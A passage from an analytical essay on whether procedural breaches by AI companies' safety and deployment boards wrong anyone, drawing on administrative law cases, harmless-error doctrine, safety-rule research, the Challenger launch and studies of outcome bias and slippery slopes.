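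The argument depends heavily on how readers react to John's case. Someone could say that the coin toss seems wrong only because it might have kept him in prison. In a chapter of *Procedural Justice and Relational Theory* (Meyerson, Mackenzie and MacDermott, 2021), Denise Meyerson offers an argument that relies less on intuition. No legal system can afford perfectly accurate procedures, so unless every real system is unjust, a fair trial can reach the wrong verdict. She argues that if a trial can be fair without being accurate, it is hard to see why accuracy should be the only purpose of fairness. Her argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because a thing can sometimes fail at its only purpose, as a smoke alarm does when it misses a fire.

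### What the courts held in Osborn and Brockie

The UK Supreme Court accepted part of this view in *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013). The Parole Board, which decides whether prisoners are safe to release, had refused three prisoners a hearing in person and decided their cases on paper. Lower courts had upheld the refusals, partly because a hearing seemed unlikely to change much. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the prisoners (UKSC Blog, *New Judgment*, 2013).

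Lord Reed, who gave the judgment, agreed that hearings improve decisions. Administrative Law Matters' *The Basis of Fairness in Administrative Law* identifies two further reasons he gave for holding them. The first is respect for people whose rights are at stake, who should be able to take part in the decision if they have something relevant to say. Lord Reed cited an eighteenth-century judge's remark that even God heard Adam before passing sentence. God already knew what Adam had done, so the hearing cannot have been meant to improve accuracy. The second reason is the rule of law, since officials who have to listen to people are more likely to act as the law requires.

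The court also held that a prisoner's chances of release could not determine whether he should have a hearing, because he might need the hearing to show that he had a chance. One of the three men, James Reilly, eventually received a hearing in 2011, and the board still refused to release him. The Supreme Court still held that the earlier refusal to hear him was unfair. Under the Parole Board's subsequent *Practice Guidance for Referring Cases to Oral Hearings* (2013), members could no longer refuse a hearing on the ground that it would not materially affect the outcome.

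*Osborn* supports Crummey less than it first appears to. All three men had disputed facts or offered explanations that a hearing could have tested, so the court could have ruled for them on grounds of accuracy alone. The court recognised that unfairly refusing a hearing was a wrong, but said it would not normally bring damages under human rights law unless the prisoner lost his liberty as a result.

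The High Court dealt with the question more directly in *Brockie v The Parole Board* (2025). Daniel Brockie absconded nine days after his release from prison in 2022 and stayed at large for more than two years. Once he was back in prison, he had no realistic chance of early release. Judge Tindal held that fairness could still require a hearing purely so that a prisoner in this position could take part, for example if mental illness or a learning difficulty kept the prisoner from taking part effectively in writing.

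The judge was not convinced, however, that Brockie needed a hearing on the facts of his case. Brockie had sent the board nothing while he had no lawyer, reportedly because of poor literacy and mental health. But his solicitors later made his case fully in writing, and that was enough, provided that the board considered it. The board had not done so properly. Under its rules, a second member should have decided afresh whether to hold a hearing. That member had only reviewed the first member's reasoning, and had answered the point about Brockie's difficulties by noting that he had been told of his right to write to the board. The judge quashed the refusal and left the board to decide again, with or without a hearing.

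Brockie won because nobody had engaged with what his lawyers wrote. The judge could not say that a proper second look would very probably have led to the same refusal, so the case is not an example of a court ruling against a breach it knew to be harmless. The judge's broader statement about participation did not decide the case. He heard argument only from Brockie's side, because the board and the Ministry of Justice stayed neutral, and a higher court might take a narrower view.

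### Standing in the group

Lind and Tyler proposed that people judge their standing in a group by how its authorities treat them, which gives a reason to care about procedure that does not depend on anyone's rights. *Procedural Context and Culture* (Lind, Tyler and Huo, 1997) lists three things people look for: that the authority means well by them, that it treats them with the dignity due to a full member, and that it decides on the facts without bias. In surveys of students in the United States, Germany, Hong Kong and Japan, having a say seemed to make a procedure feel fair because of what it implied about these three things.

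On this account, a committee member whose colleagues never ask for her opinion may feel slighted even if she expected to lose the vote. Tyler and Sevier (2014), in *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy*, describe a strong version, probably too strong, in which people value fair procedures for these signs of status and inclusion and not as a way of finding the truth. *The Role of Resource and Relational Concerns for Procedural Justice* reports two studies, in El Salvador and the United States, in which the same three judgements also mattered because of what people hoped to get. The effect also varies between people. Tyler, Lind and Huo, in *Cultural values and authority relations*, found that people who were less accepting of unequal power cared more about how authorities treated them.

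This account and Crummey's differ when a breach stays secret. If John never learns about the coin, he has no reason to doubt his standing, but on Crummey's view the board has still wronged him. Meyerson and colleagues report that people who are treated poorly tend to feel a sense of injustice even when they accept that the treatment did not affect the outcome. Crummey's view fits that finding well, but a sense of injustice can be mistaken, and Meyerson and colleagues stress that psychologists describe what people believe about fairness without saying whether those beliefs are right.

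### Who has a complaint when a company bypasses its board

A deployment board decides what happens to a product, unlike a parole board, whose decision is about a particular person with an obvious interest in being there. Waldron contrasts applying a rule to a person with deciding what to do about a dilapidated house, and releasing a model looks more like the decision about the house. Applying Crummey's argument to a company therefore requires identifying someone whom the procedure was supposed to include.

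In *Brockie*, the judge reasoned that if fairness entitled a prisoner to a hearing, the outcome he had lost was the hearing itself, whatever his chances of release. By the same reasoning, if someone was entitled to a review, a company that skips it has changed an outcome for that person, even if it releases the same model.

Board members have the clearest claim. Suppose nine members of a ten-person board hold a meeting without telling the tenth and approve a release. Her vote could not have changed the result, but she lost the chance to argue and to have her objection recorded in the minutes. Like the tennis players, she took part under rules that others then broke. Her complaint is still narrower than John's, because his own freedom was at stake, while her vote was meant to protect other people's safety. It is also weaker if she had nothing relevant to add. Advisers who cannot block a release,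 such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, can complain if management ignores them, but not simply because it rejects their advice.

*Brockie* closely fits the case of dissenting staff. An employee who reports a suspected violation usually has no right to address the board. But if the company's rules promise that an officer will consider the report, the officer has to read it and form a view. An officer who only checks that the original decision looked reasonable repeats the Parole Board's mistake, even if the employee was wrong about the violation. An employee who dislikes a release but has no formal role in it has a much weaker claim to a hearing.

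The people exposed to the risk have the most at stake but the smallest role in the decision. When Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India, those users could complain that nobody had told them about the test. But nothing suggests that the joint safety board would have consulted them either. Their complaint about the skipped review is that it would have required someone to consider their safety. That complaint is serious, but it is about risk, so someone who valued procedures only for their results could make it too.

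Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that AI companies exercise something close to public power without the public's authorisation, and that better internal procedures cannot supply that authorisation. If he is right, a company that follows its own rules perfectly still leaves the public out, so breaking those rules takes little away from the public's participation. People exposed to the risk would do better to object that they had no say in the rules than that the company broke them.

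Outsiders who relied on a published promise have a different kind of claim. If a friend promises to check your house while you are away and doesn't, the friend has let you down even if nobody broke in. The California Attorney General, who relied on OpenAI's undertakings when the company reorganised, could fairly object to any breach of them. Someone who read a safety framework online and did nothing differently has much less reason to object. This argument covers deadlines and paperwork as well as hearings and votes, but it is about keeping promises in general and would apply equally to a promise about prices.

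### The objection from the late test

Anthropic's three-day overrun in 2024 is a difficult case for this view because it does not seem to have wronged anyone. No one lost a vote or a hearing, and no one had a case before a board. Crummey's examples of unfairness are failure to consult, bias and missing reasons, and a late test does not fit any of them.

The best reply relies on Lord Reed's point about the rule of law rather than on finding a particular victim. Administrative Law Matters warns that without fair procedures, officials' actions will drift away from what the law says. A company's practice can drift from its published rules in a similar way. With a fixed testing interval, outsiders know what the company will do and need not rely on its judgement each time. If staff can miss the deadline whenever they think the delay is safe, outsiders are relying on that judgement again, however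 good it is. Anthropic could have openly lengthened the interval before missing the deadline.

This reply succeeds, but it establishes only a small wrong, shared among everyone who had reason to rely on the rule. It would be hard to justify undoing a sound release over a wrong that small. Crummey's example of the careless driver suggests a more proportionate response, since an explanation and a commitment to do better can reasonably soften the other driver's anger. Anthropic offered both when it disclosed the overrun.

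## The view that only breaches that could change the result should count

If Anthropic's late test in 2024 was only a small wrong, one might fairly ask why it deserves attention. On one view, safety procedures exist to stop companies from releasing dangerous models or neglecting safeguards, so a breach matters only to the extent that it makes a bad decision more likely. Crummey rejects the premise of this view, but legislators in the United States and Britain have accepted something close to it.

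A sensible version of the view judges a breach by how likely it was to change the decision, given what people knew at the time. Suppose a board skips a security review and the model turns out to be secure. Someone who cares only about results can still object, because a board that skips security reviews will sooner or later miss a flaw. But a test that finishes three days late, on a model far from any dangerous threshold, was very unlikely to change anything, and responding to it takes time that safety staff could spend on a real danger.

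### The harmless error rule in two countries

A harmless error rule lets a decision stand despite a procedural mistake if the mistake did not affect the result. The American version dates from 1946, when the Administrative Procedure Act required courts reviewing federal agencies to take "due account" of "the rule of prejudicial error". An error is prejudicial if it harmed the party complaining about it.

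The U.S. Supreme Court gave the main explanation of these words in *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009). The case concerned a veterans' benefits law in which Congress had reused the wording of the 1946 Act, and the Court gave that wording the same meaning. Woodrow Sanders blamed a 1944 bazooka explosion for his near-blindness in one eye. The Department of Veterans Affairs had to tell him what further evidence his claim needed and which parts he and the department would each supply, but its letter left out the second point. A lower court ruled for Sanders, holding that the department had to prove such an error harmless, for instance by showing that the claimant already knew the missing information.

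By six votes to three, the Supreme Court rejected that approach as too rigid. It held that judges should look at the facts of each case, and that whoever challenges a decision should normally have to explain how the error hurt them. Sanders had first filed his claim in the 1940s and had never identified any evidence that a better letter would have led him to find, so he lost. The Court was less sure about a second veteran, Patricia Simmons, and sent her case back to the veterans' court to be reconsidered. The department had not told her how to show that her hearing had worsened enough to qualify, and she had missed a medical examination because she did not know about it.

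The Court put the burden of proof on the claimant because the claimant is usually at least as well placed as the agency to explain how the error affected them. It puts the burden on the government in criminal cases, where someone's liberty is at stake. Justice Souter, dissenting, thought the department should carry the burden here too, because the law required it to help veterans with their claims and because this would give it "a strong incentive to comply".

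The Court's practical reason counts against an AI company. The company has the minutes, test results and drafts that would show whether a skipped review mattered, and an outsider who complains about it cannot see them. A harmless error rule for AI decision bodies should therefore require the body to prove that its breach was harmless.

Even the American rule considers more than the result. The U.S. Supreme Court's list of factors that judges may weigh includes an error's likely effect on the "perceived fairness, integrity, or public reputation of judicial proceedings". On that basis, a breach that looked corrupt could count as harmful even if it left the decision unchanged.

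The English rule that Crummey criticises, section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981, is firmer. The court must refuse a remedy if it thinks it "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct. The only exception is where the court certifies that reasons of exceptional public interest justify a remedy. A public body can also raise the point at the start, and if the court agrees, the case normally goes no further.

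The government's explanatory notes to the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* (2015) give the example of an authority that fails to tell someone about a consultation. If other people made the arguments this person would have made, and the authority considered them properly, its decision will normally stand. A safety committee could reason the same way about an absent reviewer whose objections a colleague had already raised. But "highly likely" is less than certain, so a court that applies the test correctly will sometimes excuse a breach that did change the result.

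### What it costs to undo a decision

American judges have rarely applied their own rule when reviewing regulations. When an agency makes a procedural mistake, they usually strike the regulation down and tell the agency to try again. In *Remedial Restraint in Administrative Law* (2017), the law professor Nicholas Bagley argues that this habit does more harm than good.

Bagley begins with the Obama administration's 2014 plan to let some groups of immigrants who were in the country unlawfully stay temporarily. Twenty-six states sued, and the courts blocked the plan, partly because the government had skipped "notice and comment", in which an agency publishes a draft rule and replies to the public's comments. He points out that people had been arguing about the plan in public for months and that the administration had answered their main objections at length. Repeating the argument through official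 channels would have achieved little. But judges were so unlikely to call the error harmless that the administration did not ask them to.

Striking down a regulation can delay it for years. Meanwhile the agency may reassign its staff or change its priorities, and it sometimes gives up, so the public loses the regulation's benefits. Bagley also suspects that a judge who finds the penalty too harsh for the mistake may avoid imposing it by deciding that the agency made no mistake, which lowers the standard for every later case. He cites research showing that courts examine agencies' reasoning much less strictly than their famous judgments suggest, and says that reluctance to impose a harsh remedy may be one reason.

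Defenders of the strict approach say it keeps agencies careful. Bagley replies that they haven't shown this effect is large. Agencies have other reasons to follow procedures, since they want to know whether a rule will work, they need to keep the confidence of industry and Congress, and they employ many lawyers who care about obeying the law. An official would be foolish to skip a required step in the hope that a judge might forgive it years later. Bagley accepts that leniency might sometimes encourage breaches, but he thinks it would usually make no difference. Neither he nor his opponents have measurements to settle the question.

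Bagley wants judges to ask whether the breach defeated the purpose of the procedure, rather than invalidate the decision automatically. In a notice-and-comment case, they would ask whether the challengers knew what the agency planned, had a chance to object and got an answer. However, he accepts that a small-business owner caught unawares by a new rule may suffer a real injury by losing the chance to speak, even if the agency had already considered everything she would have said. He is much less sympathetic to a large corporation that makes the same complaint.

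Bagley also suggests that courts first decide whether there was an error, then hold a separate hearing on whether it mattered. An agency that argues both points at once is in the awkward position of insisting that it followed the rules and that following them would have been pointless. An AI company answering a complaint about its safety board would face the same difficulty.

Another law professor, Christopher Walker (2017), replied the next month in *Against Remedial Restraint in Administrative Law*. He agrees that some small gaps in an agency's reasoning are harmless, but he thinks that skipping public comment is more like holding no trial than like making a mistake during one. Any lenient test will excuse some breaches that mattered, and Walker considers this worse than sometimes making agencies repeat steps needlessly. He also worries about people who never go to court, such as immigrants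 without lawyers. They too benefit when a judge makes an agency correct a faulty process, but a judge who asks only whether the breach hurt the person in court may leave the process as it is.

Walker has some evidence that officials pay attention to the courts. In 2013 he surveyed people who drafted rules at nine federal departments and agencies, and 128 replied, fewer than a third of those he approached. Of those 128, 87% agreed or strongly agreed that they thought about later court review as they worked. About two in five agreed that an agency interprets the law more aggressively when it is confident that judges will defer to it, and a similar share somewhat agreed. Walker suspects that officials would also respond to a softer harmless error rule, but he did not ask them about one.

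Walker also cites a study by Connor Raso, who found that agencies avoided required rulemaking procedures more than 90% of the time when a lawsuit was unlikely. This is good evidence that the threat of a lawsuit matters, but weaker evidence against Bagley, who would keep the lawsuits and only make the penalty less automatic. Bagley is probably right that such a small change would have little effect on an agency already under pressure from several sources. But Raso's finding suggests that an agency without that pressure may avoid required procedures.

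Bagley's later essay, *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), turns from the penalties for breaking procedural rules to the rules themselves. He describes Republican bills that would "pile procedure on procedure" until agencies struggled to act or gave up. One would have required an oral hearing, with cross-examination, for every high-impact regulation. Democrats saw that such requirements would block regulation, and Bagley asks why so few of them suspected that existing procedures did the same. He would judge an agency's legitimacy by how well it achieves public goals rather than by how many constraints it works under. An essay from the Niskanen Center, a think tank, reports that "abundance" liberals such as the journalist Ezra Klein have taken up his argument.

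If Bagley is right, some breaches happen because the rule is not worth following, and the remedy is to repeal the rule. However, he criticises procedures that the law imposes on agencies, and he expects agencies to keep adopting their own. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote most of the rules that their decision bodies follow, so they have little basis for complaining that outsiders imposed too much procedure on them.

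### Rules that never quite fit the work

Research on workplace safety supports a different argument for tolerance. Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed studies published since 1986 on how organisations manage safety rules, and contrasted two views of those rules. On the traditional view, rules set fixed limits on what workers may do, and managers should suppress violations. On the second view, nobody can write a rule for every situation, so much of a skilled worker's competence is knowing how to adapt the rules. If the second view is right, a manager who punishes every deviation will punish some good work, and workers will learn to hide their methods.

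Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 members of a Dutch air force squadron for *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism* and collected 33 situations in which the squadron's goals conflicted. For example, getting permission to use land for an exercise took at least two weeks, so staff condensed the necessary information onto a single page. That shortcut was within the rules, but some others were not.

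The squadron passed these routines on informally and hid some of them from outsiders. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had tested the routines for new risks. They had chosen this squadron because it seemed good at improvising, so the study does not show how often improvisation works. But it does show a problem with quietly tolerating deviations. Nobody outside the unit can check whether a hidden shortcut is clever or dangerous.

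In *The fog of work*, Hartley, Dainty and colleagues found a similar mixture of rules and judgement in healthcare, construction and logistics. They used interviews, focus groups and 25 days of observation in each organisation. Delivery drivers combined their formal training with what they had learned from colleagues. A worker with a heavy load might ask for help if someone was nearby, but not if that person was busy. They also note that flexibility has limits. Novices need firm rules, a few rules must never be broken because the consequences would be extreme, and outsiders find it difficult to audit informal practice.

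Those limits apply strongly to a board that approves AI models. The board approves a handful of models a year, each somewhat unlike the last, and may not learn for months whether it judged well, whereas a delivery driver lifts heavy things every day and soon finds out if the method was bad. Skilled adaptation is a better defence for an engineer who changes a test procedure because the official version no longer suits the model.

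Some safety rules may protect nobody. Researchers use the term "safety clutter" for work done in the name of safety that does not make anything safer. *Safety clutter*, a June 2026 paper by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, draws on three focus groups with experienced construction safety practitioners and visits to 11 building sites. It distinguishes tasks with little value in themselves from useful tasks that become wasteful through poor design or use. Citing earlier work, it explains that organisations find it easier to add a safety task than to remove one, and that accidents tend to prompt additions. A safety framework that grows after every incident could easily accumulate clutter too.

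Raheemy and colleagues think clutter takes attention away from serious hazards, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet firmly established that it causes serious injuries. They also warn that an organisation that clears out too much may remove something that protects people. A Canadian report, *When good workers ignore the rules*, takes a stricter view of deviation in general. Its research team described deliberate rule-breaking by well-trained workers who care about safety as "a significant safety threat".

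In a companion paper with nearly the same title, *Working to rule or working safely?* (2013), Hale and Borys proposed, as an idea to test in the field, that managers monitor how people use the rules and keep revising them with the workers who follow them. Lofquist, Dyson and Trønnes quote their blunter advice to "stop bitching about the gap" between rules and practice and start closing it. This is a good argument for treating people who report deviations leniently and for changing rules that people keep deviating from, but it doesn't support leaving breaches unexamined.

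### What this would mean for AI companies

These scholars wrote about government agencies, veterans, air crews and building sites, so the case for treating AI companies the same way is an argument by analogy. The analogy fits some decisions better than others.

Suppose a company approves a new filter against misuse but forgets a required signature. Cancelling the approval would leave users without the filter while staff repeated the paperwork. In a 2008 case that Bagley cites, an appeals court similarly left an unlawful pollution rule in force because striking it down would have removed the protection it gave. But if the missing signature was on the approval of a more powerful model, delay would mainly cost the company money and might even reduce risk. The harm from delay is therefore a stronger reason for leniency towards decisions that add a safeguard than towards decisions to release a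 model.

A more general concern is that investigating breaches takes staff time, and the people best able to investigate a lapse in testing are often the people who run the tests. Anthropic's staff used their three extra days in 2024 to improve the tests, which looks like the skilled adaptation that safety researchers describe. Making them repeat the round because it was late would have wasted their time. However, asking the responsible officer beforehand for a short extension would probably have taken only a few minutes.

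Penalties may also lead companies to promise less. Bagley fears that judges will lower their standards to avoid imposing a harsh remedy. A company can avoid penalties even more easily because it writes its own rules. If a regulator fines a company for missing a three-month deadline, the next version of its framework may promise only "regular" testing. California's SB 53 gives companies this incentive by making their published frameworks binding.

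There are hints of this already. Anthropic doubled its testing interval after failing to meet the original one, and OpenAI now keeps its legal commitments separate from its main safety framework, which is stricter in places. But Anthropic had not been fined, and OpenAI needed a document to meet the new laws, so neither case shows that penalties caused the change. If penalties do have this effect, it would make sense to forgive harmless breaches so that companies keep their promises precise.

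The analogy is weakest on deterrence. Bagley worries little about leniency because he thinks agencies have many other reasons to behave well. An AI company also has lawyers, safety staff and a reputation to protect, but it faces pressure from competitors and launch dates. Outsiders can seldom sue it for ignoring an internal rule, so it resembles the agencies in Raso's study that had little reason to expect a lawsuit. Forgiving a breach may therefore encourage more breaches at a company than Bagley expects at an agency.

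### Breaches that would still count

Someone who holds this view can still object strongly to deceit. The false claim of legal clearance that Murati described did not change the result, since by her account the Deployment Safety Board reviewed the model anyway. But if she had believed Altman, the model might have gone out without a review. A false claim of clearance is dangerous for the same reason as skipping the review, and it is harder for colleagues to notice. The same objection applies to leaving a failed test out of a committee's papers, even if the committee would have approved the model after seeing the test.

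Bagley would also refuse to excuse an agency that skipped public comment to avoid scrutiny, or one that acted beyond its legal authority. In the second case, he sees no point in asking what the agency would have done if it had followed the rules. A company could take the same approach when two executives approve a plan without the trustees' required consent. Bagley would also keep the requirement that agencies give valid reasons when they decide, because he sees a substantial risk that they otherwise wouldn't. He would be unlikely to excuse a safety committee that keeps no record of its reasons.

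Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India would probably fail Bagley's standard as well as Walker's. Walker would treat the missing review by the joint board like a missing trial. Bagley would ask whether Microsoft had heard the likely objections in some other way. It apparently had, since OpenAI had advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead without giving the board a chance to stop it.

This view also gives different weight to two lapses that Anthropic disclosed together in 2024. A three-day delay would hardly count, but running tests without standard elicitation techniques would count for more, because the tests could have missed a dangerous ability.

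## The view that tolerating one breach leads to others

Bagley and other defenders of leniency judge a breach by the decision it might have changed, but some critics worry more about later decisions. Rosie Campbell testified that the precedent mattered even though Microsoft's test of GPT-4 had posed little risk. She was in effect predicting that a company that gets away with one breach will commit others. Unlike Crummey's argument about what people are owed, this prediction is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence could show it to be wrong.

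A tolerated breach could be followed by others for two reasons. The breach may reveal that the body was careless all along, in which case more are likely however this one is handled. Or tolerating it may make the body worse, because its members learn that nobody minds. A firm response to a harmless breach prevents later ones only in the second case. If the breach reveals existing carelessness, it makes more sense to watch the body closely or change who runs it.

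### What one breach reveals about a body

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of 10,000 decision bodies are unreliable. On any one occasion, an unreliable body has a 20% chance of breaking a certain minor rule, such as a testing deadline, and a reliable one has a 2% chance. Then 400 of the 2,000 unreliable bodies and 160 of the 8,000 reliable ones break the rule. Someone who learns only that a particular body broke the rule should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that it is unreliable from 20% to about 71%, because 400 of the 560 bodies that broke it are unreliable.

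This result depends on how much more often unreliable bodies commit that kind of breach than reliable ones do, and it is the same whether or not the breach did any harm. Skilled workers sometimes break impractical rules. If reliable bodies break a rule 10% of the time for that reason, a breach raises the chance that the body is unreliable to only 33%.

It also matters how the news came out. Suppose that reliable bodies disclose 90% of their breaches and unreliable bodies disclose 9%.

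| Group (invented numbers) | Unreliable bodies | Reliable bodies | Share that is unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bodies | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| Broke the rule | 400 | 160 | 71% |
| Broke the rule and disclosed it | 36 | 144 | 20% |
| Broke the rule and kept quiet | 364 | 16 | 96% |

If a body discloses its own breach, the chance that it is unreliable stays at 20%, because unreliable bodies break the rule ten times as often but are a tenth as likely to disclose each breach. If a journalist or a court uncovers a hidden breach, the chance rises to 96%, assuming that hidden breaches are equally likely to come out at either kind of body.

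Ranking AI companies by the number of breaches they have admitted may therefore mainly rank them by honesty and put the most honest last. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed its three-day overrun in 2024, whereas Microsoft at first denied that its Indian test had involved GPT-4. Even if the two breaches had been equally serious, Microsoft's would be the stronger reason for suspicion.

The exact cancellation depends on the numbers chosen. If unreliable bodies disclosed 45% of their breaches, a disclosed breach would raise the chance to 56%. They might well disclose that many if disclosure reliably earned forgiveness, since a careless company could admit its small lapses to look honest and hide the large ones. But if critics treated admitted breaches as harshly as leaked ones, reliable companies would have less reason to admit anything. Outsiders seldom know the real disclosure rates. To estimate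 them, someone independent would have to count a company's breaches and compare that count with the number the company reported.

The details of a disclosure can also be damaging. Redwood Research concluded that Anthropic's processes were inadequate because the same training error had affected several models. The critic in the Mythos dispute drew a similar conclusion about Anthropic's competence from a breach that may not have happened.

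A series of breaches does not prove that tolerance caused them. Across all 10,000 bodies in the example, the chance of a breach on any one occasion is 5.6%. Among bodies that have already committed one, the chance of another next time is about 15%, because most of them are the unreliable ones, not because anyone learned from getting away with it. To show that tolerance makes a body worse, a researcher has to follow the same people over time or choose at random who sees a breach.

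### The Challenger launch and the normalisation of deviance

The best-known study to follow one organisation over time is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), in which the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined how NASA, the American space agency, came to launch the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986. The shuttle exploded 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals, called O-rings, in the shuttle's booster rockets on flights before the Challenger disaster. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) describes how engineers found out what had gone wrong and fixed it, for instance with heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning safely, so the fixes seemed to work, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Engineers came to expect damage that would have alarmed everyone at the start, and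 slightly worse damage was then only a small step further. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

The night before the Challenger launch, the forecast was for 22°F (-5.5°C). According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, 34 people in three locations prepared for a telephone conference about it. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, the seal temperature on the coldest flight so far, but lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* recounts how the firm limit of 53°F became the much weaker statement that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness". Thiokol's managers then withdrew the objection.

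A presidential commission and much of the press concluded that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly overridden the engineers. Vaughan studied the records for about nine years and concluded that the Challenger launch was a mistake rather than misconduct. NASA staff had mostly followed the agency's procedures for reviewing and accepting risks. From mid-1985, the O-ring problem formally barred each launch until a manager signed a waiver, and a manager did so every time.

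This makes Challenger an awkward example of one procedural breach leading to others. The "deviance" was mainly in the seals, which did not perform as designed, and NASA accepted it through the proper channels. Geraghty says the idea isn't about rule-breaking as such, but also applies it to skipped checklists, each of which "makes the next one easier because it was fine last time". That extension is plausible, but Vaughan's history of the O-rings is not evidence for it. A safety board would resemble NASA more closely if it held every required review but approved slightly worse test results each time than if it missed a deadline.

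Some of the facts also fit the commission's version better than Vaughan's. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, had warned in writing six months earlier that the seals could fail and cost lives, so at least one engineer had not come to see the problem as normal. During a break in the teleconference, a senior Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. That sounds more like pressure than a gradual change in what people thought was safe. Both may have happened, and years of safe returns may have made the pressure easier to give in to.

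A more general weakness is that Vaughan studied Challenger because it exploded. Many other organisations must have accepted small anomalies for years without a disaster, and nobody holds inquiries into those. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators found that NASA had, in much the same way, grown used to foam hitting the spacecraft. This second case comes from the same agency, and it too is known because it ended in disaster. The two cases show that people can get used to warning signs, but not how often they do.

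### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested one step in Vaughan's account, that people may conclude a risky decision was good if it turned out well. Their participants were students and NASA employees and contractors. They described a manager on an unmanned spacecraft project who was short of time and had skipped a peer review and not looked into a possible design flaw. In one version the mission succeeded without trouble, in another the flaw caused trouble but the spacecraft survived by luck, and in a third the spacecraft was lost.

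Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the manager who lost the spacecraft, even though the decisions were the same in all three versions. The NASA participants made the same mistake as the students, although they had every reason to know about Challenger.

In further experiments by Dillon and Tinsley, students earned money by operating a simulated Mars rover and decided each day how much risk to take with its wheels. They all saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near-misses and made riskier choices. Its members felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the odds of a failure.

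The skipped peer review makes the spacecraft story unusually relevant to safety boards. However, every version of the manager had skipped it, so the ratings don't measure how much people hold a skipped review against someone. A near-miss, in which luck prevents an accident, also differs from a harmless breach, which leaves the decision unchanged and may involve no danger. The students who took more risks with the rover weren't breaking any rule. The experiments support the idea that a good result makes people less cautious, which is only part of the claim that tolerating one breach leads to others.

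How people respond to a near-miss seems to depend on how they describe it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people became less careful when they thought of a near-miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more careful when they thought of it as one that nearly did. In research publicised by Georgetown's business school, where two of the researchers work, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found a similar pattern among US airlines, which improved after near-misses with an obvious danger but not after those that gave no clear warning. A harmless breach at an AI company will usually give no clear warning either, so it is unlikely to prompt improvement.

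Evidence that people judge decisions by their results is much older than this research and has held up well. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told people what a decision-maker knew and how the decision turned out, and found that they rated the same decision higher when it turned out well. The paper's most frequently repeated experiment had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) and found the same bias.

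Ethical judgements seem to follow the same pattern, though the evidence is less consistent. In *No harm, no foul*, Gino, Moore and Bazerman reported six studies in which people condemned the same questionable conduct more strongly when it happened to end badly. In *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, Li, Moore and colleagues (2025), including Bazerman himself, repeated a related experiment and failed to confirm its main result.

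Better support comes from researchers with no connection to that group. In *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, Kneer and Skoczen ran ten experiments with 2,043 people and recorded their hypotheses in advance. When an action led to harm, participants thought in retrospect that harm had been more likely, and so they judged the person more negligent and more to blame than when nothing happened. This suggests that people would judge a committee more leniently for skipping a review if the model it approved was safe than if it was dangerous. That helps explain why people tolerate harmless breaches, but it does not show whether the committee would then skip another review.

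### The doubtful evidence on gradual erosion

For years, an experiment with pennies in a jar seemed to give the most direct answer to whether tolerating one breach leads to others. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) asked 76 people, most of them students, to approve or reject estimates of how much money a jar contained. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that it was accurate to within 10%. They earned 4% of each estimate they approved, so high estimates paid better, but the computer checked one in ten at random and charged them $5 for approving an inaccurate one.

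Across four studies, Gino and Bazerman reported that people were more likely to accept inflated figures after a gradual rise than after a sudden one, partly because they failed to notice the gradual change. They called this a slippery slope. Participants decided whether to approve estimates of the money in jars, which held about $10 throughout. For half the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, they rose by 40 cents a round to $14. Approving a $14 estimate was worth only about six cents on average after allowing for the penalty, so participants had little financial incentive to do it.

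A safety board that tolerated a delay of three days, then a week, then a month would fit this pattern. But the finding is no longer safe to rely on. Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that a direct replication had failed to confirm the result and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. He posted this on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record who handled the data in their joint papers. He also reported that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had the raw data.

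According to *The Fraudulent Science of Success*, an internal Harvard investigation concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four papers. She denies it. The four do not include the penny-jar paper or the one on judging conduct by its result. The failed replication is reason enough to set the penny-jar result aside, whatever the truth about the other papers.

Researchers disagree about whether people's own conduct worsens in the same way. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes experiments in which people cheated at twice the rate when the opportunities started small and grew. The researchers advised managers to deal with minor misconduct before it escalates. But *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017) reports four experiments in which people were more likely to commit serious corruption when they got the chance straight away than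 when they had committed minor forms first. If serious misconduct often occurs without minor misconduct first, a board that stops every small breach may still be unprepared for a large one.

### Seeing other people break a rule

A tolerated breach might also spread from one person to another. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, studied this in online experiments with 14,034 people. Each participant moved a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light, to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The stated rule was to wait for green, but nobody enforced it, and breaking it hurt nobody. Waiting cost people about half of what they could have earned.

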